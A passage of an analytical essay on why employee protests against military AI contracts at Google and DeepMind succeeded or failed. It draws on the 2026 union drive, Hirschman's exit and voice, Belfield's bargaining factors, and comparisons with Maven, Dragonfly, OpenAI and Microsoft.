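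Liguori risked a lawsuit by speaking publicly, because her contract contained a non-disparagement clause that barred her from criticising the company for life. Her interviews led other British employees to look for the same clause in their own contracts, and dozens joined an internal discussion of it. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), summarising a Washington Post investigation, notes that British law protects some disclosures in the public interest even after an employee leaves, but does not protect all criticism. Staff therefore could not be sure what they were allowed to say. One told the Post that if Google could not enforce the clause, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) also quotes this remark.

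Google did concede on this point. It removed the restriction on former employees from contracts for new hires, and in early November an executive told UK staff that Google would not enforce it against people who had left. Existing contracts stayed the same, and employees wanted them rewritten because a company can go back on an assurance more easily than on a contract. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that by 1 December Google was considering amending them retroactively, and credits Liguori's campaign. The timing supports this explanation, at least for the assurance to former staff. The changes did not alter any military contract, but they made it safer for employees who later resigned to explain why.

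### The union drive

Liguori had also been part of an effort to unionise DeepMind's London staff. It began in February 2025, when Google removed the weapons pledge, and became public in May 2026, a week after the Pentagon deal. The Communication Workers Union (CWU) announced that 98% of its members at DeepMind had voted to seek recognition. That figure is weak evidence of opinion across the laboratory, because only union members voted, and people who had joined during a campaign against military contracts were likely to support recognition. The CWU's announcement, *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026), does not give the number of voters.

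The CWU and a second union, Unite, then wrote to management asking for voluntary recognition and gave it ten working days to agree or accept mediated talks. The staff behind the request wanted Google to stop the American and Israeli militaries using its AI and to restore its old pledge on weapons and surveillance. Beatrice Nolan (2026) reports in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that they also asked for an independent ethics body and a right for each employee to refuse work on moral grounds. The demands to end military use and create an ethics body closely resemble demands in the DeepMind letter two years earlier.

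On 19 May DeepMind declined voluntary recognition but offered to meet the unions through Acas, the public conciliation service. A spokesperson called this "a standard next step". The talks went badly. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, complained that senior managers had left the talks to human resources staff, who treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". DeepMind's spokesperson, Tom Hewett, replied that the company had acted in good faith and had listened to employees who opposed a union as well as those who wanted one. Both statements come from a WIRED report that Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026) summarises.

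On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that handles such disputes, for statutory recognition, which can oblige an employer to bargain. They asked it to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, whose result would bind the company. The committee may also have to decide which workers the claim covers, known as the bargaining unit. Estimates for DeepMind range from about 1,000 people in product-focused roles to the 1,200 that Steinhorn gives for London. At the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, a disagreement over the bargaining unit sent the UK staff's claim to a committee hearing in October, according to Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026).

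Steinhorn wrote on 1 December that DeepMind's staff would vote "soon", but gave no date and did not mention a ruling by the committee. The organisers hoped that more than half of the office would take part and that most of those would vote in favour. Meanwhile, after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces, Google had agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit at its UK offices, according to *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026).

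### What a recognised union could bargain over

Even if the union wins the ballot, it might still have no say over the military contracts. Statutory recognition obliges an employer to negotiate over pay, hours and holiday. The two sides can agree to discuss other subjects, but the union cannot force the employer to add them, and even on pay the employer does not have to accept the union's terms. DeepMind has been careful to stay within these limits. In Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026), a spokesperson describes the rejected request as one to bargain "on pay, hours and holiday", with no mention of weapons. Steinhorn reports that management now argues explicitly that employees cannot use bargaining to decide which contracts or technologies they work on.

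The organisers want a collective agreement that lets them withdraw their work from projects such as automated killing or indiscriminate surveillance. Management appears to be right that the law does not entitle the organisers to negotiate one, so they would have to persuade DeepMind to widen the talks, perhaps by conceding on pay or threatening to disrupt its work. In May the CWU spoke of "research strikes", in which staff would stop improving products such as Gemini, but Liguori told Steinhorn in December that she was not suggesting a strike was close.

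The right to refuse work is the demand DeepMind could most easily grant, because it concerns an employee's own duties and would leave every contract in place. An ethics body would need the cooperation of Google's leaders in California to have any say over cloud sales. To end military use altogether, Google would have to give up agreements that DeepMind's managers in London did not make and probably cannot cancel.

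## What separates the protests that worked from those that did not?

About one in twenty Google employees signed the Maven petition, and about the same share of DeepMind's staff signed the 2024 letter. Google gave the Maven petitioners part of what they wanted but gave the DeepMind staff nothing. In theories of bargaining, the number of people who object matters less than how much the company would lose by ignoring them and how much they would lose by continuing.

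### When leaving helps and when it hurts

The economist Albert Hirschman combined exit and voice in a single theory in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When people leave an organisation, its managers notice but learn little about what went wrong. Managers learn far more when people speak up, but speaking up is tiring and sometimes dangerous. Because everyone shares in any success, each person also has a reason to leave the effort to others.

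Managers listen more to critics who could leave, especially those who would be hard to replace. A credible threat to leave therefore strengthens a protest, though actual departures often weaken it. Hirschman pointed to struggling state schools, where the parents best able to press for improvement may move their children to private schools, and the state schools then get worse. Some autocrats have let their critics emigrate to weaken opposition at home. Loyalty can help by keeping the most effective critics in place long enough to complain.

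Resignations at Google could put pressure on executives, but they also removed campaigners from the company. The dozen employees who resigned in 2018 left while thousands of colleagues were still campaigning inside Google, so executives had reason to fear more resignations. In 2026 Alex Turner wanted Jeff Dean to threaten to resign, because the threat would help the campaign more than his departure would. Turner and Sofia Liguori then left months apart, after Google had signed, and the opposition inside DeepMind lost two of its most active people. Resigning doesn't always end an employee's influence, though. Google gave way on its non-disparagement clause after Liguori had resigned and spoken to the press.

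A threat to leave also depends on having somewhere better to go. Beatrice Nolan reported that by May 2026 OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted Pentagon terms similar to Google's. A researcher who objected to those terms could still move to Anthropic, a university or a start-up, but had fewer options than before.

Later work on Hirschman's theory distinguishes complaints to the people in charge from talk among members, which usually has to come first. If Laura Nolan is right that Google closed many of its mailing lists after Maven, the company made that talk harder without forbidding anyone to complain.

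### Five sources of bargaining power

Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, tried to explain why AI workers had been winning. He took bargaining power to be the ability to harm an opponent that refuses a deal while limiting or withstanding the damage to one's own side. He then applied five factors from Dau-Schmidt and Ellis's work on unions and employers.

- **The product.** Online services need constant maintenance, so a company cannot easily sit out a dispute with the people who run them. A company that relies on the public also has more to fear from bad publicity. Belfield thought Google more exposed than Palantir, which depends on a few large clients.
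- **The structure of bargaining.** This covers unions, employment law and contracts. Belfield thought it favoured employers, because few technology workers had a union and non-disclosure agreements kept many quiet even after they left.
- **Dependence on skilled staff.** Companies doing AI research could not carry on with a skeleton crew or quickly find replacements.
- **The labour market.** Estimates of the number of AI specialists ranged from 22,400 to 300,000, but salaries of $300,000 to $500,000 for people with little experience suggested that there were too few.
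- **Commitment to collective action.** In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over a product they thought might harm society, against 5% of all technology workers.

Belfield judged that every factor except the structure of bargaining favoured the employees.

### How many people signed

About 4,000 employees had signed the Maven petition by mid-May 2018, equal to 4.7% of the 85,050 people employed by Google's parent company, Alphabet, at the end of March. Belfield's lower count of 3,000 signatures gives 3.5%. TIME put the nearly 200 signatories of the 2024 letter at some 5% of DeepMind's staff, which implies a total of about 4,000 employees.

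The 2026 letter had much less support. Alphabet (2026) reported 194,668 employees at the end of March, so 1,000 signatures would be 0.5% of staff. That count comes only from one anonymous researcher. Fortune (2026) reported about 600 signatures, which would be 0.3%. The organisers would have needed more than 9,000 to match the share of employees who signed the Maven petition.

Low participation may therefore help explain the failure in 2026, but it cannot explain why Google treated the Maven petition and the DeepMind letter so differently, because nearly equal shares of staff signed them.

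The two shares also measure different things. The Maven petitioners were 4.7% of the company that held the contract. The DeepMind signatories were 5% of one division and about 0.1% of Alphabet, and they were objecting to contracts that belonged to Google Cloud. But 200 people at an AI laboratory may be harder to replace than 200 from across Google. The most useful figure would be the share of signatories among the people needed for a particular contract, but the published counts do not include it.

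### The three letters compared

To Belfield's five factors the table adds participation, the size of the concession, publicity, rivals' conduct and government pressure.

| | Maven petition, 2018 | DeepMind letter, 2024 | Staff letter, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | 4.7% of Alphabet | About 5% of DeepMind, 0.1% of Alphabet | About 0.5% of Alphabet |
| Product | Mainly consumer services funded by advertising | The same, with a larger cloud business | Cloud at 18% of revenue and growing fast |
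| Structure of bargaining | No union, but busy internal forums | No recognised union; about 50 dismissals over Nimbus protests weeks earlier | No recognised union; fewer forums; a third of original signatories anonymous |
| Dependence on skilled staff | High | High for research, lower for running existing cloud contracts | High for leading researchers, probably falling for other engineers |
| Labour market | Strong demand for engineers | Layoffs in the industry, strong demand for AI researchers | Much the same, with more automation |
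| Commitment | About a dozen resignations, refusals to help recruit, weekly questions to executives | A letter, with no public threat to leave | A letter and scattered resignations, then a union drive in London |
| Concession sought | One contract worth about $10 million a year, and a ban on warfare technology | An end to all military access, which would have included Nimbus | Refusal of all classified work |
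| Publicity | Three months of leaks and coverage before the decision | None until three months after the letter | Coverage of the letter a day before Google confirmed the deal |
| Rivals' conduct | Others willing to take over | Amazon shared the Nimbus contract | OpenAI and xAI had signed, Anthropic had refused |
| Government pressure | No known threat to Google | No known threat, but contract terms reportedly barred withdrawal | Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic two months earlier |
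| Result | Contract lapsed, and Google adopted a narrower policy | No demand met | No demand met |

Google had no recognised union in any of the three disputes and needed skilled AI researchers in all of them, so neither condition explains much about why the results differed.

The strongest candidate explanation is the size of the concession employees demanded. In the Maven letter, the same employees made two demands of the same executives. Google let a small contract expire but accepted only part of the proposed ban on warfare technology. Signatures, press coverage and the labour market were the same for both demands, but Google would have given up far more by accepting the full ban.

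Three letters to one company are also too few to show which of ten possible causes mattered. Several of the causes tend to occur together, because committed employees talk to reporters, which creates publicity. Anyone who fills in such a table also already knows how each dispute ended, and will be inclined to find bargaining power where the protest worked.

OpenAI's Pentagon deal, from the same year, offers some evidence about the effects of publicity and government pressure. Beatrice Nolan reports that it led to dissent among employees, customer boycotts of ChatGPT and at least one senior resignation. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said that OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. OpenAI could see how the Pentagon treated Anthropic as well as Google could, so government pressure did not rule out every concession. OpenAI was probably more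 exposed to public anger than Google, because ChatGPT users could cancel their subscriptions to the product in dispute. However, OpenAI kept the contract and made concessions only on its terms.

### Dragonfly, OpenAI and Microsoft

In August 2018, two months after Google retreated from Maven, The Intercept revealed Dragonfly, the company's project to build a censored search engine for China. About 1,400 employees signed a letter that month asking for more openness and an ethics review that included ordinary staff. In November another group publicly demanded cancellation. The protesters had much the same leverage as the Maven petitioners, with an experienced network of organisers, embarrassing publicity and resignations, including research scientist Jack Poulson's. Google had not launched the product, so it had no customers to let down. Work had largely stopped by the end of the year, and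 in July 2019 a Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had terminated the project.

Politicians may deserve as much credit as the staff for the end of Dragonfly. Vice-President Mike Pence had called on Google to end the project, and members of both parties in Congress attacked it. The government and the staff were therefore pushing in the same direction, whereas in 2026 they were opposed. The Intercept also reported that Google's privacy staff had objected to the project's use of search data and that the project's engineers then lost access to the data. If so, a few employees with authority over a necessary step may have done more than the hundreds who signed. The organisers doubted that they could keep winning this way, and in an email quoted by Belfield, two of them called fighting one project after another "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

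The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023 is the clearest example of a threat to leave. After the board dismissed Altman on 17 November, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed the letter. It demanded that the board reinstate him and resign, or they would move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Within five days Altman was on his way back, and all but one of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

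The OpenAI employees had nearly everything that Hirschman's theory calls for, including somewhere else to go. They also had powerful allies in Microsoft and other investors, who wanted Altman back, and many stood to make money from a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. The board might have given way to the investors alone, but the investors' case was much stronger because the staff were about to leave. The letter is a poor model for a protest against a military contract because the signatories were defending their chief executive, and staying with him put neither their pay nor the company's revenue at risk.

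The 2025 dispute at Microsoft is closer to those at Google. No Azure for Apartheid, a group of current and former employees, wanted the company to end all its contracts with the Israeli military. Its members interrupted company events, camped on the headquarters campus and occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Microsoft dismissed several of them. On 25 September it cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, but kept the rest of its business with the ministry.

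The main rival explanation is an investigation by the Guardian and two partner publications, which had reported in August that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Smith credited the reporting and said Microsoft's terms did not allow its technology to be used for mass surveillance of civilians. The investigation was probably the more important cause, because the group had been protesting for over a year without this result. But employees may have contributed to the investigation, since the reporters drew on leaked Microsoft documents.

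This case also suggests that the DeepMind letter lacked the evidence it needed. Smith said that the reporters had information Microsoft could not look up itself because of its privacy commitments to customers. Their information gave Microsoft evidence that one customer had broken an existing rule, and the company could respond by withdrawing a few services. The DeepMind signatories suspected a similar violation, but they had to ask Google to investigate.

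In the Maven, Dragonfly and Microsoft disputes, the company made a narrow concession after weeks or months of damaging publicity. The OpenAI board conceded far more, but it faced losing almost its entire staff.

### How Belfield's expectations held up

Belfield expected most of the conditions that favoured employees to continue, but he was unsure about the supply of AI specialists and the unity of people in the field.

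He thought the companies' products were unlikely to change dramatically, but Google's did shift towards business customers. In early 2018 Google earned $26.6 billion from advertising and $4.4 billion, or 14% of its revenue, from cloud services, phones and the app store, according to Android Authority (2018). By early 2026 the cloud business alone brought in $20 billion of Alphabet's $109.9 billion in revenue, or 18%, according to Alphabet (2026). Cloud revenue had grown 63% in a year, and the cloud business's operating profit had tripled. Google still earns most of its money from services the public uses, but it now has more to lose by offending large customers, including governments.

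The labour market split in a way Belfield did not foresee. Laura Nolan said in 2026 that layoffs had weakened employees and that companies hoped AI might replace engineers. The anonymous DeepMind researcher also thought automation had made resistance harder. But leading specialists remained expensive. According to AlphaSense's *Alphabet Inc Earnings* (2026), research and development costs rose 36% in the third quarter, mainly because of pay for AI talent and depreciation. This split probably left a few researchers with more bargaining power than in 2018 and most of their colleagues with less, which helps explain why Turner concentrated on Dean.

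Belfield was largely right about the structure of bargaining. He expected employers to keep the advantage, though he noted that some politicians wanted to strengthen unions by law, which would shift the advantage toward workers. DeepMind's unions were still seeking recognition in December 2026.

Belfield also suggested that employees might hold a veto, so that large American AI companies would not work widely on autonomous weapons unless the government, the managers and the staff all agreed. The 2026 Pentagon agreement does not directly test this, since it covers a general model and contains a weak clause about such weapons. But it shows that Google could put its AI on classified military networks over the objections of its staff. Employees in 2018 seem to have had the power to make a decision harder for management rather than to block it, and by 2026 management was willing to accept that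 difficulty.

His more cautious judgement has held up better. He wrote that the activists had "temporarily paused, and perhaps lastingly complicated" relations between the military and technology companies. Whether that counts as success depends on when it is judged. The Maven petition looked like a victory in June 2018 and a greater one that October, when Google withdrew from JEDI. By April 2026 little remained of that victory except some officials' distrust of Google. The DeepMind letter could still come to look more successful if a recognised union wins the right to refuse work.

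### Wider evidence and the case for stronger tactics

For *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide* (2025), Abdalla and a colleague searched American newspapers for reports of workers taking action at Google and Microsoft. They found 153 actions up to March 2025 in 11,859 articles. Anonymous leaks and quiet internal protests such as petitions each made up 22%, and lawsuits 16%. Only 22 of the actions, or 14%, were about war or Palestine. Reported actions peaked in the late 2010s and then declined.

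The decline may partly reflect what newspapers chose to print, as Abdalla acknowledges. About 40% of the actions overlapped with those in another database of technology workers' protests, so each list omits many actions. Both also omit anything that stayed private, such as when a few engineers object to a military bid and their manager either drops it or ignores them.

Abdalla also argues that successes have become rarer, because companies now retaliate more and sign contracts they cannot cancel under pressure from workers. This fits what happened over Nimbus. But he recorded the dates and types of actions, not their results, so the claim rests on well-known examples. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, finds that resistance seems to have lessened, but cites Abdalla's study as part of the evidence.

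Abdalla asked current and recent employees of the two companies to compare 37 kinds of action. They saw four at a time and picked the most and least effective, and the most and least risky. Actions they considered riskier also tended to seem more effective to them, with a correlation of 0.58. They rated strikes and disruptive workplace protests as the most effective forms of protest and the riskiest. They considered resigning in protest much more effective than leaving quietly, and only slightly riskier. Only five people completed a full set of comparisons, and all the participants had taken part in such actions, so the scores describe what a few activists believe.

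Abdalla concludes that the movement needs a "radical flank", a group with bolder aims and methods that makes moderates seem reasonable to deal with. He cites the argument that Martin Luther King gained from officials' fear of Malcolm X. His list of possible actions includes sabotage and violence, which his respondents rated as the most effective and riskiest category. He admits that research on radical flanks is mixed and that much of it concerns democracies, whereas a company can dismiss people.

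The 2024 protests at Google tested the idea that a radical flank helps moderates. In April, Google dismissed about 50 workers after sit-ins over Nimbus. The politely worded DeepMind letter of the following month should have benefited, but Google met none of its demands. Microsoft's partial withdrawal in 2025 fits Abdalla's theory better, though the newspaper investigation explains it at least as well. Neither case supports sabotage or violence, which would harm people or property and give a company an easy reason to ignore other protesters.

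The case for strikes is stronger. Employees who stop improving Gemini put pressure on Google for as long as they hold out, and unlike those who resign, they are still there to negotiate. The "research strikes" that the Communication Workers Union raised in May 2026 would work this way only if enough hard-to-replace employees took part.
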